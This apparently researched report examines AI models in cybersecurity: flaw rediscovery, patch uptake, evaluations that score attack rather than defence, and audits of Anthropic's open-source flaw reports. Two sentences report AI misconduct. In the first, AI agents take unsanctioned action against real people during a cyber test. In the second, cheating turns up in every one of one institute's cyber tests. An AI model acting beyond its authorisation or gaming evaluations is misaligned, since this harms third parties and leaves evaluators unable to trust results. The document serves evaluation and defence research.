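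Two larger studies appeared in 2017, and their results seem hard to reconcile. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart of the RAND Corporation, a US research organisation, examined exploits for undisclosed flaws. According to CyberScoop, they estimated that other people had discovered 0.87% of a given stockpile of such flaws after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after 14 years. The average flaw lasted 6.9 years before it became public. The Intercept (2017) reported that about a quarter lasted a decade or more, another quarter lasted less than 18 months, and severe flaws were no more likely than minor ones to become public quickly.

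Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, used more than 2,600 vulnerabilities from Chrome, Firefox, Android and the encryption library OpenSSL, and counted how often different people had reported the same one. They found a rate of 12.7% overall, with 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the repeat discoveries came within a month of the original report. (The Schneier here is the same Bruce Schneier who now doubts Glasswing.)

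These figures come from a corrected version of the paper, which was first released in July 2017. About two weeks later, in *What You See Is What You Get*, Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes. The Chrome data had included duplicates generated by Google's testing software and repeat reports from the same person. Removing these and cleaning up the Firefox data lowered both rates somewhat but didn't change the conclusions.

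The two studies can both be right because they looked at different flaws. RAND studied flaws that somebody had turned into exploits and kept secret. Herr and colleagues studied bug reports for some of the software most heavily searched for flaws, where many people look in the same places at the same time. They mention Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that went unnoticed for about two years until two teams found it within days of each other.

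RAND's one-year figure and the Android figure are close to the two values of p in the illustration, but neither study measured p. Most of the second finders in bug databases are researchers who report what they find, whereas p requires an attacker who finds the flaw and then uses it. But attackers do not file bug reports, so some rediscoveries never appear in the data. It would be reasonable to start with a p well below the rediscovery rate for ordinary flaws and raise it for software that attackers care about.

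### Whether AI models find the same flaws

Ozment listed several reasons why two people might find the same flaw, starting with their use of similar tools. Many bug hunters now use the same few large language models (LLMs).

If two teams each find 100 of a program's 10,000 flaws by searching at random, they can expect to have one flaw in common. If both use similar tools that steer them towards the same 200 easy flaws, they can expect to share 50. Anthropic's search method could well have this effect, because the model ranks the files and starts with the most promising. Another team whose model ranked them similarly would start with many of the same files.

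Maintainers of open-source software say duplicate bug reports have become common this year. Willy Tarreau, who works on the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, said in a comment that Willison (2026) reposted in early April that the kernel's security list was receiving five to ten reports a day, up from two or three a week about two years earlier. Most were correct. Tarreau said the list was also receiving duplicates every day, which had never happened before, because different people were finding the same bug with the same or slightly different tools.

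In late April, Clemens Lang (2026), who works on cryptography at the Linux company Red Hat, wrote that independent groups using LLMs were reporting the same flaws while these were still under embargo (known only to the finder and those fixing them). A day later, the kernel developer Greg KH (2026) wrote in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that duplicate reports were arriving within the few days it takes to merge a fix. In May, Douglas Bagnall (2026) of Samba, a program for sharing files between different operating systems, told the same mailing list that "maybe a third" of his project's valid security bugs were being reported more than once.

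Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that duplicate reports had made the kernel's security list almost unmanageable. According to new kernel documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, several researchers often report the same AI-found bug on the same day. TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* quotes Torvalds's conclusion that such bugs are "pretty much by definition not secret".

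At least one person on the mailing list, who signs as ROI AI (2026), disagreed. They had sent about a dozen reports to a major project, and nobody had called any of them a duplicate. This is a small sample from someone with an interest in AI bug hunting. But the maintainers' evidence is also informal, since none of them published a count, and it comes from the projects that bug hunters most want to search.

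More duplicates also don't prove that the models work alike. If ten times as many people search a program, they will find the same flaws more often even if each searches at random. Bagnall added that the invalid reports at Samba had so far all been invalid in different ways, which is weak evidence that the tools are not just producing the same text for everyone. They seem to invent many different flaws, and their reports match when they find one of the limited number of real ones.

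The older studies therefore probably understate how often people rediscover flaws that public models can find. A long embargo no longer looks safe for a well-known open-source program, although RAND's rediscovery rate of 0.87% after 90 days had made one look safe. But this evidence is of little use for judging the restricted models, because public tools have so far missed the flaws that only those models can find.

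A high rate of rediscovery can also raise or lower the value of a model's contribution, depending on who would have found the flaw next. If it would have been an attacker, p is high and the fix was worth a lot, but if it would have been another researcher, someone would have reported the flaw anyway and the first finder only saved a few days. The duplicates at Samba and on the kernel list were all reports to maintainers, so they show directly that defenders had other ways of finding those bugs. It is plausible to infer that attackers were finding them too, since criminals can pay for the same tools.

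### Slow installation and the risk from disclosure

Software makers publish their fixes, but Mosk acknowledges that the makers' records do not show whether or when users installed them, and so cannot show how secure the software is in use.

The share of systems that get an update varies widely. Bagnall describes colleagues whose full-time job seems to be planning upgrades to OpenStack, a system for running data centres, while their own workstations update curl automatically. The installation term, u, could be close to 1 for the workstations within days but stay low for the data centre for months.

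Industrial equipment is patched even more slowly. The IAPS brief cites a 2024 TXOne Networks survey of 150 respondents in critical infrastructure, in which only 15% of organisations applied patches monthly or more often. Most sectors patched quarterly or less often. Nearly half of the respondents blamed a lack of staff or expertise, and about as many worried about stopping operations. If an operator patches once a quarter, a new fix waits more than six weeks on average. Some older machines will never get a fix because the developer no longer supports them, and for those f is zero.

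Meanwhile, attackers have become faster. IAPS cites a public tracker, Zero Day Clock, which shows the average time from disclosure to exploitation falling from 2.3 years in 2018 to 23 days in 2025 and 20 hours by April 2026. These averages cover only flaws that were exploited, so they do not give a value for e. The latest averages may also be too low, because a flaw disclosed in March could not have shown a two-year delay by April.

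Still, there are good reasons to think AI raises e. Rescorla cited earlier research in which intrusions stayed fairly rare while attackers had only a description of a flaw, then rose sharply once a tool for exploiting it was circulating. A model that can build an exploit from a patch provides that tool almost immediately. Bagnall uses this point to argue against giving up on coordination. Even if AI-found flaws are no longer secret, he argues, it has become more important for everyone to release the fix at the same time, at least when the concern is opportunistic attackers with little skill.

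An e of about 0.01 is not unreasonable for large companies' software. According to Mosk, before the launch attackers exploited 1.4% of the Glasswing companies' vulnerabilities within a month of disclosure, including flaws that were already under attack. The figure could be higher for an easily exploited flaw in equipment that owners rarely update. Those are the conditions in the last row of the table, where finding and publishing flaws does more harm than good.

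This does not mean defenders should stop looking for flaws. If attackers get similar models, p also rises, and leaving the flaws alone becomes the worse choice. But then how quickly patches are installed matters about as much as how good the model is. In the illustration, cutting u from 0.7 to 0.3 removes three quarters of the benefit, even if e stays at 0.01. Rescorla recommended more automatic patching for much the same reason.

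### Benefits and costs outside the formula

The formula covers only attacks that use a flaw someone could have found and fixed. Many intrusions need no new flaw. An attacker may use a stolen password or find a database left open to the internet.

A model can help a security team notice such an intruder, work out what he has touched and remove him. This mostly reduces h, because an attack that lasts an hour usually does less harm than one that lasts a month. Rescorla suggested in 2004 that some of the effort spent on finding flaws should go into response and recovery instead. If he was right that finding flaws has little benefit, a model's most useful work may be in response and recovery, which counts of vulnerabilities don't include.

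Models can also run penetration tests. IAPS says these tests are too expensive for many defenders and require scarce experts, so automation could make them available to organisations that have never had one. A test on a hospital's network may find no new software flaws, but it can reveal a weak password or a server that still lacks last year's patch. In the formula, part of that benefit is a higher u for flaws that others found long ago.

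The formula also doesn't cover fraud prevention. When Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent transfer, there was no software to repair. The value of stopping the transfer is easier to state than that of most bug fixes, because the sum was known and the theft was already under way.

The formula leaves out the drawbacks of finding and fixing flaws. Maintainers spend time on false or duplicate reports, owners take systems offline to install patches, and a faulty patch can itself cause an outage. A full accounting would subtract these losses and the cost of running the model.

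The largest omission may be flaws that never reach users. If a programmer has a model review new code and corrects a mistake before release, nobody has to install anything and no announcement alerts attackers. In effect, f and u are both 1, and e is zero. If programmers had caught all 1,000 flaws in the illustration this way, the benefit at p = 0.05 would have been 50 units instead of 19. IAPS regards prevention during development as the most effective long-term measure, because one correction can protect thousands of organisations without their having to act. Such corrections normally get no CVE, so few of them would appear in the public record even if a model were very good at this.

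## Why published tests score attacks more often than defence

Most published test scores for restricted models measure how well they attack. An AI developer or a government institute gives the model a flawed program or a simulated network and records how far its attack gets. The result can show that a model is dangerous, but not how many flaws a software maker would fix, how many system owners would install the fixes, or how soon a security team would remove an intruder.

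### Twelve tests, none of defence

The count below covers four documents from 2026. Two are system cards, the reports on abilities and risks that developers publish with new models. Anthropic published one for Mythos Preview and another, *System Card* (2026), for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The other two are posts by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April) and *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May). The May post also covers OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

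A test counts as attack if the model succeeds by breaking in or building an exploit. It counts as defence if the model succeeds by fixing a flaw, noticing an intruder or stopping an attack. Finding or reproducing a flaw is dual-use, because attackers and defenders both have to do it.

| Test | Where it appears | What the model has to do | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Mythos Preview card | Solve small break-in puzzles | Attack |
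| Outside testers' challenges | Mythos Preview card | Solve more such puzzles | Attack |
| Outside testers' networks | Mythos Preview card | Take over simulated networks | Attack |
| Outside testers' sandboxes | Mythos Preview card | Escape from a sealed environment | Attack |
| Firefox 147 | Both cards | Turn known crashes into an exploit | Attack |
| ExploitBench | Mythos 5 card | Build exploits for part of the Chrome browser | Attack |
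| Expert challenges | AISI, April | Find and exploit a weakness | Attack |
| Timed tasks | AISI, May | The same, on tasks with an estimated human time | Attack |
| The Last Ones | AISI, both posts | Take over a simulated company network | Attack |
| Cooling Tower | AISI, both posts | Attack a simulated industrial system | Attack |
| CyberGym | Both cards | Reproduce a known flaw from a description | Dual-use |
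| OSS-Fuzz | Mythos 5 card | Find a flaw without hints and start to exploit it | Dual-use |

Ten tests measure attack, two are dual-use and none measures defence.

The exact figures are uncertain because the table may count some tests twice. Anthropic identifies the outside testers only as external partners, and if AISI was one of them, some of its exercises may be repeated. AISI's expert challenges and timed tasks may also overlap. Removing every possible repeat would leave seven attack tests.

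Some of the sorting is debatable too. In *ExploitGym*, Wang, Schiller and colleagues (2026) point out that defenders use exploits to judge how severe a flaw is, decide which patches come first and check that a protection works. A reader who agrees could move the Firefox test and ExploitBench to the dual-use group, but there would still be no defence tests.

The count leaves out AISI's own tests of Mythos 5, tests of whether people can get round a model's safeguards, and OpenAI's system cards. Irregular's outside evaluation of OpenAI's model, *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, follows the same pattern, with scores for network attack simulation, vulnerability research and exploitation, and evasion. Anthropic's later cards also keep to attack tests. In July, Anthropic added two benchmarks to its card for the general-purpose Claude Opus 5, including ExploitGym, Wang and colleagues' exploit-building benchmark.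 The September card for Mythos 5.1 also uses ExploitGym, alongside the older tests (Anthropic reports that the new model beats Opus 5 on almost all of them).

Most of Anthropic's published evidence about defence consists of bug counts and partners' testimony in its Glasswing updates. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic argues that the model's potential, "especially in defensive cybersecurity", justifies the risks its behaviour can pose. None of the card's cyber tests measures that potential directly.

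### Attacks on undefended networks

AISI's expert-level challenges use a format called capture the flag. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a target system, and the model has to find and exploit a weakness to read it. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time. Before April 2025, no model could complete a task that hard.

Each challenge tests one skill, but a real intruder has to complete many steps in a row. AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks with a chain of weaknesses. One range, The Last Ones, imitates a company's network. The model starts with a foothold inside and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that this would take a person 20 hours. In April, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16.

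Cooling Tower is a seven-step attack on an industrial control system, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but this gave power station operators little reassurance because the model got stuck in the ordinary computer network that leads to the industrial equipment.

By May, AISI had a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3 of 10 for the older version. With so few attempts, that rise could be luck, but the newer version also finished Cooling Tower, a range the older one never completed, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

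The simulated networks AISI used to test Mythos Preview had no active defenders or defensive software, and the model was not penalised for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. The Decoder notes the same about the GPT-5.5 tests. AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company networks once it is inside them, and said it could not tell how the model would do against a well-defended system.

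AISI also wrote in April that undefended ranges would soon be so easy that they would not distinguish between the best models, and that it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. In July, it still described its ranges as lacking active defenders. No post title on AISI's blog up to 26 October announces a defended range. AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a routine cyber test, and AISI spent part of the autumn changing the security of its test systems, which may explain some of the delay.

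Irregular's results suggest that defences would lower the scores. GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time in network attack simulation, but only 52% of the time in evasion, which presumably means avoiding detection. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did almost as well at evasion, scoring 51%. Irregular found that Astra could consistently exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, but saw no successful attacks on fully hardened ones.

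### Building exploits

In Anthropic's Firefox test, the model receives crashes that Opus 4.6 found in Firefox 147 and that Mozilla fixed in version 148. The model has to work out which crashes an attacker could use, choose one and turn it into an exploit that copies a secret file. The test runs only the browser's JavaScript engine, without the sandbox that normally contains an attack.

Opus 4.6 had managed this twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did it reliably, but almost every success relied on the same two bugs, whichever crash it started from. When Anthropic removed those two bugs and reran the test, Mythos Preview still did better than the older models, and across the tests it used four different bugs. Even this test measures a skill defenders could use, because a maintainer with many crash reports and little time needs to pick out the dangerous ones.

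ExploitBench divides the work of exploiting a flaw into smaller steps. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript, and gives the model a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch. With V8's normal protections switched on, the model can earn up to 16 flags for each flaw, for steps ranging from crashing the program to running arbitrary code. In the runs Anthropic tabulates, the model was automatically prompted to keep trying if it stopped early. Mythos 5 earned 78% of the available flags, Mythos Preview 69% and GPT-5.5 34%.

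Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test gives the model fully patched open-source programs and no clues about where to look. A crash that shows a memory error earns the lowest mark, and taking control of what the program does next earns the highest. Mythos 5 got the highest mark on 13 of about 830 targets, one more than Mythos Preview.

ExploitGym is much larger than ExploitBench. Wang and colleagues collected 898 real flaws: 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 and 193 in the Linux kernel. For each flaw, the model gets the program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It has two hours to build an exploit that reads a secret flag. Because the model might have used an easier flaw or copied a published exploit, a second AI agent reads the record of the attempt and decides whether the model used the intended flaw.

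With standard protections such as randomised memory addresses switched off, Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of the 898 flaws, GPT-5.5 on 120, GPT-5.4 on 54 and Opus 4.6 on 15. Switching the protections on reduced the success rates substantially, though not to zero. Mythos Preview solved more of the flaws in ordinary programs and V8 than GPT-5.5 did, but GPT-5.5 solved 22 in the Linux kernel to Mythos Preview's 12. This fits Fort's claim that no single model is best at everything.

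University researchers designed ExploitGym, but employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google co-authored it. Anthropic also helped produce the Mythos Preview results, so the comparison was not fully independent of the developers.

The table compares the main results. GPT-5.5's CyberGym score is from Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*, the ExploitGym counts are from Wang and colleagues, and the other figures are from Anthropic's Mythos 5 card.

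| Test | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym, flaws reproduced | 83.8% | 83.1% | 81.8% | 78.1% |
| OSS-Fuzz, any crash | 80.0% | 76.7% | – | 61.5% |
| OSS-Fuzz, ability to overwrite memory or better | 32.4% | 31.1% | – | 18.2% |
| ExploitBench, flags earned | 78% | 69% | 34% | 40% |
| ExploitGym, exploits built | – | 157 of 898 | 120 of 898 | – |

The four models score about the same on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce a flaw that someone has described to it. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into an attack, Mythos 5 scores more than twice as high as GPT-5.5. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, argues that benchmarks on which the best models were already close to the maximum score had hidden how much better Mythos Preview was than GPT-5.5 at building exploits.

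Test conditions can change a score as much as a new model does. Machine Heart gives GPT-5.5 about 26% on ExploitGym, but the count of 120 out of 898 works out to 13%. A longer time limit or a better harness could explain a gap of that size. ExploitBench also became outdated quickly. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 100% on the original and 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months.

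### Why developers test attack

Developers run these tests mainly to decide how tightly to restrict a model, and their rules for that decision describe attacks. Anthropic's framework has two cyber tiers. A Tier 1 model gives meaningful help with known attack techniques but still needs people to complete a large operation. A Tier 2 model runs whole operations by itself and develops new techniques. Anthropic placed Mythos 5 in Tier 1, but thought its scores were high enough to justify the extra filters in Fable 5.

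OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) explains Astra's Critical rating in similar terms. Given suitable tools, the model can find unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them without human direction, even in well-protected systems. A model that only wrote patches, even perfect ones, would cross neither company's threshold, so a patching test would not help either company decide whether a model crosses its threshold.

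Attacks are also easier to score than defence. In a capture-the-flag test, the tester only has to check whether the model found the secret text. To score a patch, the tester has to check that the flaw is gone, that a slightly different input does not bring it back, and that the program still does everything it did before. Attack tests still need some protection against cheating. AISI reported in July that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests, and ExploitBench reruns each exploit with the program's memory arranged differently so that the model cannot reuse an address it has seen.

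Embargoes delay results from real defensive work, but they do not explain why so few tests score defence, since testers can use old flaws whose patches are already public. ExploitGym has the official patch for every flaw and normally hides it from the model. The same flaws could therefore be used to test patching, with the official patches as a guide for marking.

Defences also have to meet a higher standard of proof than attacks. Zhang (2026), in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, observes that an attack paper only has to break one system under favourable conditions, while reviewers expect a defence to hold across many systems and against attackers who adapt to it. Zhang counted the papers cited in 16 literature reviews and found 644 on attack and 518 on defence. In security journals and conferences, attack papers outnumbered defence papers by about two to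 one.

Those papers are about attacks on AI systems, such as tricking an image classifier, not attacks by AI models on computers. Still, if the higher standard were the main cause, we would expect the two fields to be about equally lopsided. Zhang's field produced roughly four defence papers for every five on attack, while the twelve tests above include no defence test. The purpose of the system cards better explains why defence tests are missing.

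Zhang also points out that companies often keep their defences private, so the public literature can be short of defensive results even when the defences work. This applies to Glasswing too, because its partners have no duty to publish any comparisons they make.

### The same pattern in biology

Researchers who study biological misuse often run uplift trials, which compare how well novices do a task with and without a model's help. These trials measure how much the model might help someone make a weapon. Anthropic also sorts its own biological tests by the kind of weapon a model might help with. The Mythos 5 card defines CB-1 as help with known chemical and biological weapons and CB-2 as help with new ones. Anthropic treated the model as CB-1 and judged that it fell short of CB-2, but thought that without safeguards it could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

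The card also covers general life-science skills, such as structural biology and troubleshooting laboratory protocols, which would be useful to vaccine developers and many other biologists. But it has no section on protective work, such as recognising an outbreak early. AISI's October post on filtering the training data of biological models is about protection in a narrower sense, since it measures how well filtering keeps a model from learning dangerous things.

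### Tests that score defence

In *Cybersecurity AI*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025) tested attack and defence together. They ran 23 matches between two teams of AI agents on Hack The Box, a security training platform. Both teams in a match got identical machines containing security flaws. One agent on each team protected its own machine while another attacked the opponent's, and the platform deducted points if a team's services stopped working. Each match lasted 15 minutes, and every agent used Claude Sonnet 4, a public model from 2025.

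| Result | Teams, out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking agent got into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defending agent patched at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Patched a flaw and kept all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Patched, kept services running and had no intruder | 7 | 15.2% |

Defence succeeded about twice as often as attack when patches were allowed to disrupt services, but it had no advantage when the services had to keep running. The defending agents often broke services by changing things unrelated to the flaw, such as remote login settings. A hospital could not accept a patch that took its booking system offline, so the 23.9% success rate for defence with services still running is closer to what a defender cares about.

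Balassone and colleagues describe the result under the stricter conditions as near-parity, but 46 teams are too few to establish that. The difference between 28.3% and 23.9% is compatible with anything from a 14-point advantage for defence to a 22-point advantage for attack. The two jobs also weren't equally hard, because the defending agent started with the administrator's password to its machine, while the attacking agent had only a network address. In some matches, there was no intrusion only because the attacker failed to find a way in. However, counting entry as success was generous to the attackers, since only one team went on to take full control of a machine.

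Two of the researchers work at Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software used in the matches, and the researchers urge defenders to adopt open-source tools of this kind. But they also reported that defence's advantage disappeared under stricter measures, a less flattering result for a tool they were promoting to defenders.

The software security company Endor Labs tested whether models can repair flaws in real code without breaking it. Anthropic's Fable 5, running in Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, passed the functional checks on 59.8% of tasks but the security checks on only 19.0%. Fable 5 sends flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8, so these results do not measure Mythos 5, which might do better.

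A developer who wanted to publish a patching score would not need to invent a test first, because suitable material has existed for some time. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems competed to find and patch flaws. Balassone and colleagues cite it as a demonstration of automated patching. BountyBench, a set of 40 tasks based on real bug bounties, covers patching as well as exploitation. Both are older than Mythos Preview. Wang and colleagues list seven more benchmarks that do not require an exploit, with 105 to 1,658 tasks each. These cover reproducing flaws, writing patches and writing secure code.

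OpenAI may have come closest to publishing a score for defence, with its restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber. Machine Heart reports that the model scored 69.8% on SEC-bench Pro, against 63.1% for the ordinary GPT-5.5. Wang and colleagues place the original SEC-bench among the benchmarks that do not require an exploit. But an overall score does not show how much of the gain, if any, came from better patches.

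Security operations, the daily work of watching for intruders, has had less testing. SecurityBrief US describes a benchmark from Simbian, a security company, which uses real records of computer activity. It varies the context so that models cannot rely on memory, checks each answer against known facts and tracks the cost of detection. SecurityBrief concluded that current frontier models "still fall well short of acting as stand-alone cyber defenders". Simbian designed the benchmark itself, but the task is much closer to a hospital security team's work than anything in the twelve tests.

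Most defenders will have analysts who ask the model questions and check its answers, rather than relying on it to guard a system alone. The natural test is therefore a controlled trial in which some analysts have the restricted model and others have the best public one. None of the cyber tests in the two Anthropic cards or the AISI tests in the table involves human defenders.

In a less formal defensive exercise, engineers and security staff at AISI spent two weeks using a range of frontier models to look for faulty settings in a test copy of their own research platform. They found and fixed several real problems, including a previously unnoticed one in their cloud systems that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. But AISI had no second team searching the same platform with other tools, so the exercise cannot show how much the models contributed.

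The contest and Endor Labs' test used public models, and DARPA's contest came too early. The only score for a restricted model, on SEC-bench Pro, may not reflect patching.

### What an attack score implies about defence

A high attack score is some evidence of the danger defenders face. In ExploitGym, the model is given a flaw that somebody has already found and described, so it starts roughly where an attacker would after reading a security advisory. Higher scores for public models are therefore a sign that e, the chance that disclosure prompts an attack, is rising.

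The score is also relevant to penetration testing. The simulated networks in the Mythos Preview card contained outdated software, configuration errors and reused login details, which a tester might also find in a real hospital. A model that can work through such a network could probably help find those weaknesses. But hospitals also need a tester who does not crash the equipment, and AISI's ranges, for example, did not penalise careless actions that would set off alarms.

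The link to repair work is much weaker. Anthropic found that Opus 5 had become better at identifying flaws but remained well behind Mythos 5 at exploiting them, so even these two closely related skills do not improve together. Patching is less closely related to either. Opus 4.8 reproduced 78% of the flaws in CyberGym, while Fable 5, which relies on Opus 4.8 for flagged requests, passed the security checks on 19% of Endor Labs' repair tasks. The tasks differ too much for a precise comparison, but a team that had chosen its model by the CyberGym score would not have known about the gap.

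The writer Drew Breunig, cited in Willison's *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now* (2026), draws a more direct conclusion from the attack scores. Breunig noticed that Mythos Preview got further in AISI's range the more tokens it used. If a model keeps finding exploits for as long as somebody pays, Breunig reasons, a defender has to spend more tokens looking for them than attackers will.

Breunig's equation is plausible for finding flaws, and it would make attack scores a rough guide to what defence costs. It leaves out some of the defender's advantages, such as the fact that one fix stops every attacker who would have used that flaw. But it also assumes that a flaw is harmless once the defender has found it, even before it is fixed. Some maintainers were already asking Anthropic to send its reports more slowly, and a larger token budget would only have given them more to read.

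## How many reported flaws are real, serious and fixed

Anthropic has published more figures on its scan of open-source software than on any other use of Mythos Preview. Outside security firms have checked thousands of the findings, and maintainers have assessed some too. The figures give a rough idea of how many findings end in a fix, but some are too loosely related for a ratio between them to be meaningful.

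### The May scan, stage by stage

By 22 May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects with Mythos Preview, with these results:

| Stage | Flaws | Who judged them |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates of any severity | 23,019 | The model |
| Rated high or critical | 6,202 | The model |
| Assessed by people | 1,752 | Six outside firms, and in a few cases Anthropic |
| Valid | 1,587 | The same reviewers |
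| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 | The same reviewers |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 | Reviewers, maintainers or the model |
| Reported flaws that maintainers had patched | 75 | As for the 530 |

Each row down to the 1,094 is a subset of the row above it, but the 530 reported flaws are not a subset of the 1,094. Some maintainers had asked for raw findings, so Anthropic sent out 1,129 reports that nobody had checked. The 530 include 175 flaws from these reports that the model had rated high or critical. That leaves about 355 serious flaws that people had reviewed before Anthropic reported them.

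Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws. Together with the 355, that makes 1,182, more than the 1,094 in the table. The 1,094 excludes flaws that the model had rated medium or low, and reviewers had probably raised some of those to serious.

Maintainers had fixed 14% of the serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Dividing the 75 patches by all 6,202 flaws gives a fix rate of 1.2%, but maintainers did not know about most of those flaws.

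Anthropic also published totals for all severities on its separate disclosure dashboard. Coopersmith (2026), an engineer at Oracle, quoted them to a security mailing list in *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*. In total, 1,596 flaws had been reported across 281 projects, and maintainers had patched 97 of those flaws. Coopersmith explained that "disclosed" on the dashboard meant reported to maintainers, not made public.

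The two sets of totals are easy to mix up. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Reveals Claude Mythos AI Helped Discover More Than 10,000 Vulnerabilities* (2026) gives 1,726 as the number of valid flaws among the 6,202, but the correct number is 1,587. The 1,726 apparently comes from the count for all severities.

Subtracting the serious reports from the total leaves 1,066 of medium or low severity, and maintainers had fixed 22 of these, or 2%. Serious reports were about seven times as likely to lead to a patch, presumably because maintainers deal with the most dangerous flaws first. But nobody had checked 954 of the 1,066 reports before Anthropic sent them, so poor quality may also explain the low rate.

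### The estimate of nearly 3,900

Reviewers had confirmed that 62.4% of the assessed flaws were high or critical in severity. Applying that rate to 6,202 flaws gives about 3,870, so Anthropic wrote that the scan was on track to surface nearly 3,900 serious flaws in open-source code, even if the model found nothing more.

This assumes that the 4,450 unassessed flaws were like the 1,752 assessed ones. Anthropic did not say that the firms picked their cases at random. If they began with the most alarming or best-documented flaws, a smaller share of the rest will be confirmed. If the rest were confirmed at half the rate, the total would be about 2,500.

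Later data support part of the estimate. On its dashboard for 2 November, Anthropic (2026) reported that outside firms had by then reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009 of them as valid, or 94.2%. The rate in May was about 91%, so it did not fall as reviewers worked through more than three times as many cases. (The November figures cover all severities and include findings from newer models.)

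But Anthropic's definition of a valid finding is generous. It includes real bugs that somebody had already reported, and bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix because attackers can't normally reach the faulty code. Anthropic calls the number of patches a more reliable sign of impact, though a slow one.

Some of the flaws Anthropic reported also duplicate others it reported. According to its *About this dashboard* (2026), the company found many such duplicates in the autumn and stopped counting them. The 3,900 may include some, so two or three thousand distinct serious flaws would be a safer estimate from the May data. That is still a lot for one company to find in a few months.

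### How serious the flaws are

In September, Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck audited Anthropic's public ledger of the flaws it has reported or plans to report. The ledger gives a cryptographic hash for each flaw and adds details as the flaw moves towards publication. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

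Maintainers usually give their rating in a published advisory, so this comparison mostly covers flaws they accepted. It leaves out the reports they rejected or ignored, which were presumably less serious on average.

Anthropic attributes the difference to project-specific rules that maintainers apply and Claude has no access to when it rates a flaw. One project may rate a flaw critical that another would rate low. This is plausible, and maintainers can be wrong too, but a company deciding what to patch first needs to know how dangerous a flaw is in its own setting, which is closer to what a maintainer judges. Garrity suspects that Claude's ratings are generic and complains that Anthropic does not publish the individual scores behind them.

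Claude's severity ratings look much more accurate in the November dashboard. Outside firms gave exactly the same rating as Claude to 88.0% of 1,868 flaws they had reviewed. Claude had rated 1,430 flaws high or critical, and the firms confirmed that 1,373 of them (96%) belonged in those two groups. In May, the firms had confirmed 69% of the valid flaws that Claude had rated high or critical.

Claude may have improved, but case selection probably explains much of the rise. The November comparison covers only flaws in the ledger, and Anthropic gives priority to reporting high and critical ones. If a firm downgrades a flaw to low, Anthropic has less reason to report it, so the flaw is less likely to appear in the comparison. Even in this favourable sample, the firms agreed with only 170 of Claude's 302 critical ratings, though they lowered most of the others only to high.

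### VulnCheck's audit of the ledger

Garrity started from 26,153 candidates, of which 2,736 had reached the ledger by September:

| Status in the ledger | Flaws | Share of candidates | Share of ledger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported, no fix recorded | 2,096 | 8.0% | 76.6% |
| Withdrawn | 245 | 0.9% | 9.0% |
| Fixed | 202 | 0.8% | 7.4% |
| Not yet reported | 191 | 0.7% | 7.0% |
| Duplicate | 2 | under 0.1% | 0.1% |

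Garrity published the percentages in the third column, and those in the fourth are calculated from the same counts. His 0.8% for fixed flaws is low partly because it is a share of all candidates. Anthropic defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected vulnerability that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. Some candidates are not flaws, and maintainers are unlikely to fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. Of the flaws that the ledger lists as reported or fixed, 8.8% had a fix.

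Anthropic partly invited the harsher calculation in May by presenting the 23,019 candidates as vulnerabilities the model had found, cautioning only that their severity was estimated. Garrity's percentage is a fair measure of how many of those candidates had been fixed, but not of how often the model was wrong.

He also doubted Anthropic's rate of valid findings, then 91.4%, because the ledger held more withdrawn and duplicate entries than fixed ones. But those counts don't show that the rate is wrong. Anthropic withdraws an entry when it retracts a finding, but also when the finding repeats a known issue or when someone edits the details and the hash changes. A flaw can also be real even if its maintainer hasn't fixed it yet.

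His evidence about flaws that others fixed first is more damaging. Eighteen of the revealed flaws already had a patch when Anthropic reported them. In June, Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* also noted that AISLE, Fort's company, had found and fixed a flaw in OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it.

The dashboard and the ledger also disagree about how many flaws maintainers have fixed:

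| Date of the count | Patched, according to the dashboard | Fixed, according to the ledger |
|---|---|---|
| May to June | 97 | 27 |
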